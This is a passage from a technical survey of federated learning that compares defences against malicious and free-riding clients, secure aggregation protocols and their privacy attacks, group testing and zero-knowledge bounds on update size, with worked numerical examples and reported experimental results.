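The simplest response is to draw larger samples. In the example with 20 malicious clients among 100, drawing 20 per round instead of ten cuts the chance of a malicious majority from about one in 250 to one in 12,500. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sample size that is large enough to keep an honest majority in every one of $T$ rounds with probability $q$:

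$$\hat n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-q)\bigr)}{D(\tfrac12, \beta)} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the malicious share of all clients, and $D$ measures how far that share is from one half. For 500 rounds and 99% certainty, the server needs 26 clients per round if 10% are malicious and 57 if 20% are.

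For small federations, the formula tends to overestimate how many clients the server must draw per round. In an experiment on FEMNIST with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, whereas the formula requires 57. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the exact sum shows that 27 per round are enough.

Dropouts can quickly use up that safety margin. The analysis assumes that every client the server draws sends an update. With 27 clients per round and no dropouts, the chance of losing the honest majority at least once in 500 rounds is about 0.3%. If honest clients drop out 10% of the time and malicious ones never do, that chance rises to about 9%.

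As long as the honest majority holds, Allouah and colleagues guarantee that the squared gradient falls to the order of

$$\frac{\hat b}{\hat n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

where $\hat b$ is the number of malicious clients that the rule is set to tolerate in a sample, $K$ is the number of training steps each client takes per round, and $\sigma^2$ and $\zeta^2$ are again the noise in honest gradients and the limit on how much they differ between clients. The guarantee requires smooth error functions, uniform random selection and a known upper limit on the number of malicious clients. More training steps per round help, because they average out noise that attackers could hide in.

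Sampling more clients eventually stops helping much. With 1,000 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 500 rounds, sampling about 20% of the clients already achieves the best possible order of error.

### Limiting how much one round can change

Malinovsky and colleagues accept that malicious majorities will occur and limit the damage. In their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the server keeps a running estimate $g_t$ of the overall gradient and moves the model by $-\gamma g_t$. In most rounds, clients don't send their gradients. Each sends the difference between its gradients at the new model and the previous one, and the server shortens any difference longer than

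$$\lambda \,\|w_{t+1} - w_t\|$$

It combines the shortened differences with a robust rule and adds the result to $g_t$. An honest client's gradient can't change much when the model has barely moved, so a suitable limit preserves most of the information from honest clients. The limit also tightens as the model settles and takes smaller steps.

Suppose the model has one parameter, $g_t$ is 0.1, the step size $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 2. The model moves by 0.01, so the limit is 0.02. Even if every client in the next round is malicious, the median of their differences can only move the estimate to between 0.08 and 0.12. Under ordinary median aggregation, those clients could set it to any value.

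Errors in the estimate would still accumulate over many rounds. In a small random share $p$ of rounds, the server therefore draws a larger group, requests full gradients and recalculates the estimate from scratch. This group must be large enough to guarantee an honest majority. With 20 malicious clients among 100, it needs 41 clients, because any 41 include at least 21 honest ones. If some of those honest clients drop out, the guarantee no longer holds.

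The convergence proof assumes smooth error functions, the same limit $\zeta^2$, and a known upper limit below one half on the share of malicious clients. If all honest clients have the same data, the gradient shrinks to zero. Otherwise, an error proportional to $\zeta^2/p$ remains, so recalculating less often weakens the guarantee. The proof also uses the hypergeometric sum to limit the step size, which must be smaller when malicious majorities occur more often.

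In the main experiment, 15 honest and five malicious clients trained a simple classifier, and the server drew four per round. Malicious clients would be the majority in about 3% of rounds. Training converged to the best model with the limit, but without it the shift-back attack kept the model near its starting point, even though every client had the full dataset. The limit also helped in tests with neural networks on non-IID data, but those tests used a variant that has no proof.

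Full gradients take a lot of computation, because a client has to process all its data for each one. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026), a dissertation by the method's first author, includes an analysis that does not require them.

### Letting absent clients vote

The server can also keep the honest majority by counting the clients it didn't draw. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, store a vector $m_i$ for every client. It is the client's momentum, a running average of its past gradients. In each round, the server draws each client with probability $p$ and updates the vectors as follows:

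$$m_i^t = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\, g_i^t & \text{if the server draws client } i \\ (1-\alpha p)\,m_i^{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of a new gradient $g_i^t$. The server then applies a robust rule to all $n$ vectors, old and new. Suppose five of 25 clients are malicious, and in one round the server samples two of them and one honest client. If the server applied the rule only to the new updates, two of the three inputs would be malicious. When it includes the stored vectors, at most five of the 25 are malicious.

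This method, called DeMoA, is similar to MIFA but uses a robust rule instead of a plain average. It also shrinks a client's stored vector while the client is away, so a poisoned vector fades. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.1$, the vector loses 1% of its length per round and half in about 69 rounds.

The same shrinking affects honest clients that are away for a long time. Their vectors approach zero, which counts as a vote for leaving the model unchanged. If many honest clients left, training with a median would probably slow down before the attackers could take over. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the server draws every client with the same probability, independently in each round, and that all clients take part in the first round.

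Under the usual conditions on smoothness, noise and differences between clients, the remaining error is of the order of $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share. This error doesn't grow when the server draws fewer clients, unlike the error in Malinovsky and colleagues' guarantee. But the theorem holds only when very few clients are malicious. Otsuka and colleagues give an example for the simplest case, where $\delta$ must be below $1/(600(1-p))$, or fewer than one client in 540 at $p = 0.1$. They call the condition mild because it doesn't tighten further as $p$ approaches zero.

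In Otsuka and colleagues' experiments, 20% of the 25 clients were malicious, far beyond that limit. Malicious clients would outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.05% at $p = 0.5$. Even with robust aggregation, two standard methods collapsed within the first pass through the data on CIFAR-10 at $p = 0.1$, and by the fourth pass on MNIST at $p = 0.5$. DeMoA had the highest final accuracy in most settings. The variant of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP for neural networks was usually stable but less accurate, and Otsuka and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to its limit on updates.

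DeMoA did poorly with some aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues also didn't test an attack designed to exploit the stored vectors.

### Late updates that look like attacks

Without rounds, the server must also handle honest updates that are out of date. Suppose a client's data are best fit by $w = 4$. The client downloads the model at $w = 0$ and calculates the gradient $w - 4 = -4$. By the time the gradient arrives, the model has reached $w = 5$, where the client's correct gradient would be 1. The honest update now has the wrong sign and is four times too large, like an update from a sign-flipping attacker. An attacker can produce the same effect by training honestly and sending the result late.

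Updates also arrive one at a time, so the server has little to compare each one with. One malicious client can send many in a row, so even the last ten updates may all come from it.

Kardam, a method from 2018, was an early attempt to solve both problems. For each client, the server records how much the gradient changes relative to the change in the model, and it rejects updates with an unusually high ratio. It also gives stale updates less weight and limits how often a client can contribute. Kardam assumes that fewer than a third of clients are malicious and that at least $f + 1$ of any $2f + 1$ consecutive updates are honest. The 2022 survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* describes the frequency limit as too harsh for asynchronous systems.

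Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, judge each update by the server's own data instead. The server calculates a gradient $v$ on a small validation set, rescales each client's gradient $g$ to the same length and accepts it if

$$\gamma\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ set the strictness. Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, this amounts to requiring a cosine of at least $\rho/\gamma - \epsilon/\|v\|^2$. With the settings in the experiments, the threshold is −0.08 when $v$ has length 1, so the filter mainly rejects updates that point away from the server's gradient.

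The convergence proof sets no limit on how late clients may be or how many are malicious, but it requires the validation data to resemble the training data and $v$ to be reasonably recent.

Xie and colleagues tested Kardam and Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four or eight of which reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten. Kardam rejected every malicious update but also nearly 99% of honest ones, and the resulting model was worse than one trained on the server's validation data alone. However, both settings exceeded Kardam's assumed limit of one third dishonest clients. Zeno++ rejected most harmful updates and about 50% of honest ones.

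Training can still succeed when a defense rejects half the honest updates, but a rejection is then weak evidence that a client is malicious, even if 40% of clients are.

### Comparing late updates without server data

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) needs no validation data. It sorts clients into $B$ groups, each with its own buffer on the server, and averages the gradients in each buffer. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the $B$ averages. A client that sends 100 updates in a row still affects only one of the $B$ averages.

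Using fewer buffers reduces waiting but also weakens protection against malicious clients. With 15 clients and five buffers, the median tolerates two corrupted buffers, so three malicious clients in different groups can defeat it. With 15 buffers it tolerates seven, but the server must wait for every client. If clients leave and their buffer stays empty for too long, the server empties all the buffers and regroups the clients.

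*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Catalyst, in which the server waits for the first $2f + 1$ updates to the latest model, so that at least $f + 1$ are honest even if all $f$ malicious clients are among them. The server clusters these updates, uses the largest cluster and sends out a new model. When a late update arrives, the server compares it with the updates it received for the same old version of the model, which removes much of the ambiguity about whether the update is unusual because it is late or because it is malicious. If the update passes, the server gives it less weight the older it is.

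Cox and colleagues write that Catalyst needs at least $2f + 1$ clients, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients. But the server has to collect $2f + 1$ updates, so if the malicious clients stay silent, it needs at least $3f + 1$ clients. In the main tests, with 40 clients and $f = 10$, the server needed 21 updates, so it could have lost all ten malicious clients and nine honest ones without stalling.

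Ten clients attacked by reversing their updates and multiplying them by ten. Each method trained for the same length of time:

| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kardam | 36.0% | 10.1% |
| Buffered training | 82.0% | 39.3% |
| Catalyst | 92.0% | 68.7% |

Kardam's runs broke down before the allotted time ended. In a separate test on MNIST, a backdoor succeeded 0.5% of the time against Catalyst, 12.7% against Kardam and 34.4% against buffered training. These results are for the finished model, and Cox and colleagues don't report how many late honest updates Catalyst rejected.

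### What the server has to remember

The methods differ most in what they need to know about a client that is away:

| Method | What the server keeps about an absent client |
|---|---|
| Larger samples | Nothing |
| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP | Nothing; it keeps one gradient estimate for all clients |
| DeMoA | A vector as large as the model |
| dSTAR | Nothing; it keeps thresholds from the first round |
| Kardam | How fast the client's gradient has been changing |
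| Zeno++ | Nothing, not even the client's identity |
| Buffered training | The number of its buffer |
| Catalyst | Which version of the model it has, and its updates to the last few versions |

For a model with 10 million parameters of four bytes each, DeMoA has to store 40 megabytes per client. That is 4 gigabytes for 100 organisations but 40 terabytes for a million phones. With phones, rare participation is also a problem. Allouah and colleagues point out that when the server draws a small fraction of clients, each one takes part so rarely that its past gradients are of little use.

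A record also has to belong to the right client. Xie and colleagues warn that malicious clients can fake their identities. In a synchronous round, the server can discard two updates with the same identity, but in asynchronous training a second update from the same client is normal. Being able to register new identities helps an attacker even more, because each one adds a vote in DeMoA and enough of them can put a malicious client in every buffer.

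## Can clients be checked when the server may not see their updates?

Clients can be checked only partly when the server may not see their updates. The server can test the combined update of a small group of clients, or require each client to prove that its hidden update stays within a size limit. Group tests reduce privacy somewhat and can leave it unclear which client is to blame. Size limits do not stop harmful updates that are small enough to pass.

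Hiding updates helps protect clients' privacy. A next-word model usually has some parameters that change only if the user typed a particular word, so an update can reveal which words someone recently typed, as Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) warned in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that at least one client in the group typed the word.

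### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) describe Google's protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. The numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked update looks completely random.

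Suppose clients A, B and C have the one-parameter updates 12, 5 and 30, and numbers wrap around at 100. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 75, and B and C share 58.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +40 +75 | 27 |
| B | 5 | −40 +58 | 23 |
| C | 30 | −75 −58 | 97 |

The server adds 27, 23 and 97 to get 147, which wraps around to 47. This is the sum of the three updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

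Real updates can have millions of parameters, and each parameter needs its own mask. Each pair of clients therefore agrees only on a short seed, from which both generate the same long sequence of masks. To agree on the seed, every client publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key. A can compute the seed from its own secret key and C's public key, and C can compute the same seed from its own secret key and A's public key. The server sees only the public keys, which are not enough to compute the seed.

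### Repairing the sum after a dropout

If C drops out before sending its masked update, the server can only add the other two, 27 + 23 = 50. The correct sum for A and B is 17. The extra 33 comes from the masks 75 and 58, which add up to 133, or 33 after wrapping around. C's masked update would have cancelled these masks.

The server could ask A and B for the seeds they share with C. But B might drop out before answering, and the server would then need the seeds for B's masks too. In the worst case, this could take as many attempts as there are clients.

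Each client prepares for the possibility of dropping out by splitting its secret key into shares and giving one to every other client. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the shares are points on a straight line whose height at 0 is the key. Suppose client C's secret key is 20. C picks a random slope, say 7, and gives client A the line's height at 1, which is 27, and client B its height at 2, which is 34. Anyone with both points can extend the line back to 0 and find the key, but one point alone fits every possible key. C encrypts the shares so that the server can pass them on without reading them.

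When C drops out, A and B send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, uses it to recompute 75 and 58, and subtracts the extra 33 from 50 to get 17.

### A second mask for late clients

C may only have been slow. If C's 97 arrives after the server has rebuilt C's key, the server can undo both masks by computing 97 + 75 + 58 = 230, which wraps around to 30, C's private update. No timeout can rule out mistaking a slow client for a crashed one, and that mistake would expose the client's data. A dishonest server could do the same deliberately by pretending the update never arrived.

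Each client therefore adds a second mask that it keeps from its partners, and distributes shares of that mask's seed as well. Suppose the second masks are 10 for A, 64 for B and 81 for C, so the clients send 37, 87 and 78. If C's 78 arrives late, the server can remove 75 and 58 to get 11, which is C's update plus 81, wrapped around. The server learns nothing about C's update from the 11 unless it also has the second mask.

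For each client, the server now asks the others for shares of either that client's secret key, if the client dropped out, or its second mask, if it delivered its update. With C missing, the server takes 37 + 87 = 124, subtracts the second masks of A and B to get 50, and subtracts 33 to get 17.

### False claims about who dropped out

An honest client never releases both kinds of share for the same client, but the server can tell different clients different things about who dropped out. Suppose there are ten clients and the threshold is five. The server tells five clients that C dropped out and the other five that C delivered its update. It then gets enough shares to rebuild both C's key and its second mask, and can read C's update. The protocol's security therefore depends on all clients having the same list of dropouts.

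The protocol includes a consistency check for this purpose. After collecting the masked updates, the server sends each client a list of the clients that sent one. Each client signs the list, and the server forwards the signatures to the clients. A client releases its shares only if at least the threshold number of clients signed the same list it received.

This works only if two different lists can't both get enough signatures. With a threshold of five, each half of the ten clients could sign its own list. With a threshold of six, that is impossible, unless some clients collude with the server and sign both. If three collude, the server can show one list to three of the honest clients and another to the remaining four, which gives the lists six and seven signatures. The threshold then has to be seven. In general, Bonawitz and colleagues prove that updates stay private against a dishonest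 server if

$$2t > n + n_C$$

where $t$ is the threshold, $n$ the number of clients and $n_C$ the number that collude with the server. But a threshold of seven also means that the round fails if more than three of the ten clients drop out, so protection against lies about dropouts reduces the number of real dropouts the server can tolerate.

A high threshold isn't enough without the signatures. With ten clients and a threshold of six, the server could show each client a different, carefully chosen list of six survivors. It could then rebuild the keys of six clients and learn the sum of only the other four updates, when it should never see a sum of fewer than six.

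The signatures must also belong to real clients. If the server could invent identities, it could pose to C as all the other clients and receive all of C's shares. The protocol therefore needs a trusted register of the clients' signing keys.

Even then, the server can falsely tell every client that C dropped out. C's second mask still protects its update, but the server leaves it out of the sum. The other clients can't distinguish this from a real dropout.

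Information can also leak when clients really do drop out. Suppose the sum of the clients' updates is 47 in one round and 17 in the next, when client C is absent. If the other clients' updates have hardly changed, C's update was about 30. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), which presents a newer protocol, cites research on this risk. The remedy it describes is to choose carefully which clients take part together.

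### Four phases

A client that disappears has a different effect on the sum in each phase of the protocol:

| Phase | What each client does | If it drops out in this phase |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Sends its public keys | The others continue without it |
| Shares | Sends encrypted shares of its secret key and second mask | The others leave out the masks they would have shared with it |
| Masked updates | Sends its masked update | Its update is missing, and the server must rebuild its key to repair the sum |
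| Unmasking | Releases the shares it holds for other clients | Its own update still counts |

The consistency check comes between the last two phases. If fewer clients than the threshold remain at any point, the server gets no sum. A client that disappears during unmasking has already delivered its update, so the server shouldn't record it as a dropout.

Dropouts in the third phase add a lot of computation for the server. In Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 tests with 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, the server needed about 5 seconds of computing when nobody dropped out, 181 seconds when 10% did and 414 seconds when 30% did. For each client that delivers its update, the server regenerates only that client's second mask, but for each dropout it regenerates the masks the client shared with every survivor. With 100 dropouts, the server must regenerate 100 × 900 = 90,000 extra masks. A malicious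 client could cause this work by sending its shares and then going silent.

Bonawitz and colleagues report that Google's 2019 system limited secure aggregation to groups of a few hundred phones because the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients. The system then added the groups' sums together without secure aggregation. In the 2017 protocol, each client's work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduces that growth to a power of the logarithm of the number of clients.

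### What the masks hide

The masks also hide bad updates. In the example with three clients, C could send 60 instead of 30, and the server would see only the sum, 77. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017. If the sum is obviously wrong, the server can repeat the round with other clients, but a client that merely doubles its update is hard to notice. A client can also distribute false shares, which can spoil the whole sum, and the 2017 protocol cannot identify that client. *SAFELearning* (2021) likewise warns that an attacker can submit any parameters and that the server may have no validation data to detect the damage.

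Tests such as Krum and FLDetector need individual updates, so they can't run on their sum alone. Without further checks, the server records little about each client beyond when it took part and which phase it reached.

### Testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from medical screening. A laboratory can mix samples from several people and test the mixture, and a negative result clears all of them. FedGT puts clients into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation to obtain each group's combined model. The server tests these models on about 100 examples of its own. It then clusters the models by accuracy and a one-number summary of their parameters, and treats the groups in the most accurate cluster as clean.

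The smallest example has five clients. Group 1 contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains clients 2, 3 and 5. Suppose each client has a 10% chance of being malicious and the tests are always correct.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | What the server can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | All five clients are honest |
| Contaminated | Clean | Clients 2, 3 and 5 are honest; clients 1 and 4 are each malicious with probability 53% |
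| Contaminated | Contaminated | Client 2 is malicious with probability 75%, each of the others with probability 20% |

Client 2 is the main suspect in the last case because it alone could have contaminated both groups. Otherwise, each group must contain another malicious client. The chance that at least one of the other two clients in a group is malicious is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the probability for client 2 is

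$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19^2} \approx 0.75$$

If each test is wrong 5% of the time, as FedGT's decoder assumes, the probability falls to 67%.

FedGT makes the same kind of calculation with more clients and groups. One variant estimates how many clients are malicious and flags that number of clients, choosing those most likely to be malicious. The other flags every client whose probability of being malicious is above a threshold.

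The groups must be chosen carefully, because the server can subtract one group's sum from another's. If one group contained clients 1, 2 and 3 and another contained clients 1 to 4, the difference would be client 4's update. In the example with five clients, every combination of the two sums involves at least three clients, so the updates are as private as in secure aggregation among three.

That guarantee covers only the group sums. Suppose the server flags client 2 and then obtains the sum of the other four clients' updates from the same round. If it adds the two group sums and subtracts this new sum, it gets twice client 2's update. A server that uses FedGT should therefore exclude flagged clients only from later rounds.

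### FedGT's error rates

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four, and up to five of the clients were malicious. The server ran the group tests only once, early in training. In the targeted attacks, malicious clients mislabelled one class of images, for example by labelling horses as deer.

Xhemrishi and colleagues report one combined error figure for each dataset, the average of the missed clients and the wrongly flagged clients. They define both as shares of all clients, so doubling the average gives the share of all clients that FedGT misclassified:

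| Dataset | Group tests that were wrong | Clients misclassified, estimated number flagged | Clients misclassified, probability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | 16% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 18% | 28% |
| ISIC2019, images of skin lesions | 20% | 18% | 40% |

With 15 clients, 18% is between two and three clients, and 40% is six. The combined figures don't show how many of these mistakes were false accusations. Under untargeted attacks, the shares were lower, at 12% to 14% for the first variant and 17% to 23% for the second.

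FedGT was better at stopping the attack on CIFAR-10 when it used the probability threshold, even though this variant made more mistakes. It misses fewer malicious clients but accuses more honest ones. With five malicious clients and no defence, the model mistook horses for deer almost 40% of the time. FedGT reduced this to 5% with the probability threshold and to 18% when it flagged the estimated number of malicious clients. The geometric median, which can also run under secure aggregation, reduced it to 25%.

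On the skin lesion data, some of the clients that FedGT flagged were honest but had very unusual data, and removing them sometimes improved the model. But in the untargeted attacks with three or more malicious clients, the threshold variant did worse than the geometric median because it removed honest clients whose data the model needed.

FedGT stops working when malicious clients are so common that every group contains one, because every test is then positive and the server flags everybody. With five malicious clients among 15, the chance of this is as high as 20%. Xhemrishi and colleagues also assume that attackers poison their data before training and can't change their behaviour afterwards. An attacker that could change its behaviour would only have to behave well in the one round with group tests to avoid detection.

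The experiments had no dropouts. In a group of four, a single dropout would either leave a sum of only three clients' updates or, if the threshold is four, prevent the server from obtaining a sum. The method is also limited to small federations because its best decoder's running time grows exponentially with the number of groups.

### Proving that an update is within a limit

A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. It first sends a commitment, which fixes the update but keeps it hidden. It then proves that the committed update's length is within the limit and that this is the same update it encrypted for the sum. Without the second part, a client could prove that a harmless update is short and then send a different one.

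Armadillo's proof of length relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. To prove that an update $x$ is no longer than $B$, the client finds whole numbers $a_1$ to $a_4$ such that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_j^2 = B^2 - \|x\|^2$$

Suppose the limit on an update's length is 10, so its squared length can be at most 100. The update (6, 5, 3) has squared length 70, which leaves 30, and 30 = 5² + 2² + 1² + 0². The update (9, 5, 3) has squared length 115, which leaves −15, and a sum of squares can't be negative.

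The numbers in these proofs wrap around too, at some very large $q$, so −15 is the same as $q - 15$, which is a sum of four squares. The client therefore also has to prove that all its numbers are too small to wrap around.

Armadillo also limits each parameter separately, which takes more computing. Two designs from 2026 are meant to make such proofs more efficient. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) combines the proofs for all parameters into one, whose size grows only with the logarithm of their number. It also requires the update's length to be close to a fixed value, which excludes very short updates as well as long ones. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) avoids a separate range proof for each parameter. Its clients also prove that the masks they share with each partner match. If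 the server checked only whether all the masks cancel, it could detect an inconsistency but not identify the client that caused it.

### Stopping the round or removing the cheat

Ma and colleagues compare Armadillo with earlier systems that check hidden updates. In the table, $\ell$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of clients, and an exchange is one round trip of messages between the server and clients.

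| System | How a client's computing grows | Exchanges | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | $\ell n^2$ | 4 | Disputed |
| RoFL | $\ell \log n$ | 6 | The server has to abandon the sum |
| ACORN-detect | $\ell \log n$ | 7 | The server has to abandon the sum |
| ACORN-robust | $\ell \log n + \log^2 n$ | $6 + \log n$ | The server removes the client and continues |
| Armadillo | $\ell$ plus the size of a committee | 3 | The server removes the client and continues |

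The entry for EIFFeL is disputed because Ma and colleagues list it in their comparison as able to finish the sum despite cheating clients, but say in their discussion of related work that it can't guarantee this. If the server has to abandon the sum whenever it detects cheating, one malicious client can stop every round it joins.

In Armadillo, clients encrypt their updates, and a committee of other clients holds shares of the encryption keys. The server discards any client whose proof fails. Committee members also check their shares and send the server a verifiable complaint if one is wrong. They then add up the shares from the remaining clients, so the server can decrypt the total but not the individual updates.

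For about 16,000 parameters, the two proofs about the update's size took 7.9 seconds on one thread of an Apple M4, a recent laptop chip, and all the proofs together took about 15 seconds. The time roughly doubled whenever the number of parameters did. At that rate, the size proofs for the Gboard next-word model, which has 1.4 million parameters, would take about 11 minutes, and longer on a slower phone. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models. In their tests, each parameter of an update had to be a whole number from −6 to 6, so clients would have to round their updates coarsely.

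Protocols with fewer exchanges handle dropouts better, because clients can disappear during each exchange. A protocol with nine exchanges that tolerates 10% dropouts in total can lose only about 1.1% of clients per exchange, so the server has to wait longer for slow clients. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341 seconds. Ma and colleagues estimated the ACORN-robust times because its designers never implemented it.

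Most of these tests used a committee of 512 members, so this version would suit a large population of phones but not ten hospitals. FedGT has the opposite limitation and would not suit a large population.

| Method | Cost | Dropouts tolerated | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation (2017) | 1.7 times the upload, with 1,024 clients and a million parameters | Just under a third, if up to a third of clients may collude with the server | The sum and who dropped out |
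| FedGT | About twice the communication in the testing round | Not tested | Sums of groups of four |
| Armadillo | About 15 seconds of computing and a 660 KB upload for 16,000 parameters | 10% in the simulations | The sum, who dropped out and whose proof failed |

### False accusations

Removing a cheating client creates a similar risk to false dropout claims. In ACORN-robust, the server can recover the masks of misbehaving clients to remove their updates from the sum. A malicious server could therefore accuse an honest client of cheating and read its update. Armadillo's server never recovers a client's mask in this way, but it could make committee members complain about an honest client by passing on false information. Their complaints would reveal shares that should stay secret. The privacy proofs for both systems assume that the server follows the protocol.

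RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy even against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither has a formal proof for the version that checks updates. The usual way to prove such a claim is to show that an imaginary simulator, which doesn't know the clients' updates, could produce the same messages. The simulator has to change some random-looking values after the server has decided who dropped out, but it can't if clients have already committed to those values so that the server can check them. Ma and colleagues note that a secure protocol may still be possible by other means.

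### Harmful updates within the limit

A proof of length does not show an update's direction. With 16,384 parameters and the length limit of 512 that Ma and colleagues used, a client could send 4 or −4 for every parameter. The length would be $4 \times \sqrt{16384} = 512$ whichever signs the client chose. The client could choose every sign to oppose the correct update and still produce a valid proof. A client that trains on mislabelled images, like those in the FedGT experiments, may stay well below the limit.

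Limits on update size help against attackers that enlarge their updates. Ma and colleagues cite RoFL's experiments, in which such limits stopped many severe attacks, and another study in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost eliminated enlarged backdoor updates. About one honest update in ten would exceed that limit. An honest client can scale down its update before proving its size, but this reduces the influence of its data.

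The server also has to choose the limit without seeing how long the updates are. *SLVR* (2025) uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can see. The computers set the limit at a multiple of the hidden updates' median length. They also test each client's hidden model on other clients' validation data and compare its accuracy with the previous global model's. This test could expose a reversed update, but it would usually miss a backdoor, because ordinary validation data don't contain the backdoor's trigger.

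A valid proof doesn't show that the client did any training. If the rule is an upper limit on the update's length, a client could send an update of all zeros and truthfully prove that it meets the limit.

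## How can a client that only pretends to train be caught?

A free rider sends a made-up update to obtain the finished model or a payment. A server can often catch one by checking its update for the traces that real training leaves, especially if free riders are few and copy earlier global models. A score for how much each client contributes is weaker evidence, because an honest client with poor data can score as low as a free rider, and a dishonest client can raise its own score.

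### Why the model still learns

The simplest free rider sends back the model it received, so its update is zero. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, analysed what this does to the average. Let $m$ be the free riders' share of all the examples that clients claim to have, and $\bar\Delta_t$ the weighted average of the honest updates. Then

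$$w_{t+1} = w_t + (1-m)\,\bar\Delta_t$$

Free riders shorten each training step without changing its direction, so the model still settles where the honest clients' average update is zero, as it would have without the free riders.

Suppose the honest clients alone would halve the model's distance from its best value in every round. They would need 7 rounds to reduce the distance to 1% of what it was. The number of rounds rises to 8 if free riders claim 10% of the examples, 17 if they claim half, and 90 if they claim 90%.

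In one experiment, five honest clients trained a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The final accuracy was about the same whether free riders claimed 15%, 50% or 90% of the examples. At 90%, the model's error fell extremely slowly, but accuracy levelled off early, so monitoring accuracy alone would have revealed little.

Free riders can also add random noise to the model they return. Fraboni and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the clients' errors, the model still reaches the same result on average. The noise makes the result more variable, and this effect grows with the share of examples that the free riders claim, so a free rider that wants a good model has a reason to claim few examples.

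Free riding can reduce accuracy. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested one free rider among ten clients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 4 to 8 percentage points lower than when the same client trained honestly. On two other image datasets, it changed by at most 2 points. The client had its own data, so part of the loss may come from training without that data.

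### Copies that are too smooth

A server can easily detect a free rider that sends an update of exactly zero. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) describes a better disguise, in which the free rider sends the difference between the last two global models. If the server uses plain averaging, this difference is the previous round's average update, possibly scaled down, so the free rider is resubmitting what other clients computed.

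Tests for poisoning tend to miss such a copy because they look for outliers, and the copy lies near the centre. If honest updates scatter independently around their mean, a copy of the mean is about 0.7 times as far from each honest update as the honest updates are from one another. Krum selects updates that are close to the others, so it would rank the free rider above the honest clients. Limiting the length of updates doesn't help either, and a cosine filter would accept the copy because it points in a useful direction.

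But the copy is unusually smooth, because averaging 100 updates with independent deviations reduces the deviation to a tenth of that in a single update. Lin and colleagues' detector, STD-DAGMM, uses this difference. It runs each update through an autoencoder, combines the compressed version and the reconstruction error with the standard deviation of the update's values, and measures how unusual the combination is among that round's clients, without keeping any history.

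With one free rider among 100 clients on MNIST, many thresholds separated it from the other clients, even when it added noise to hide how smooth its updates were. A simple autoencoder had failed an easier test, in which the free rider sent small random numbers. The autoencoder reconstructed these numbers better than any honest update because they varied so little.

STD-DAGMM did worse against larger groups of free riders. When 20 of the 100 clients sent noisy copies, no threshold separated them all from the honest clients. STD-DAGMM did catch all 20 in a test where clients joined only some of the rounds and the free riders added no noise. Each free rider sent the difference between the last two models it had received, which now covered several rounds of training, so its update was much larger than an honest one.

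### Clients that stop training

Lin and colleagues assumed that a free rider never trains, but an organisation might train honestly at first and stop when its budget or priorities change. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that a record over many rounds can hide this switch.

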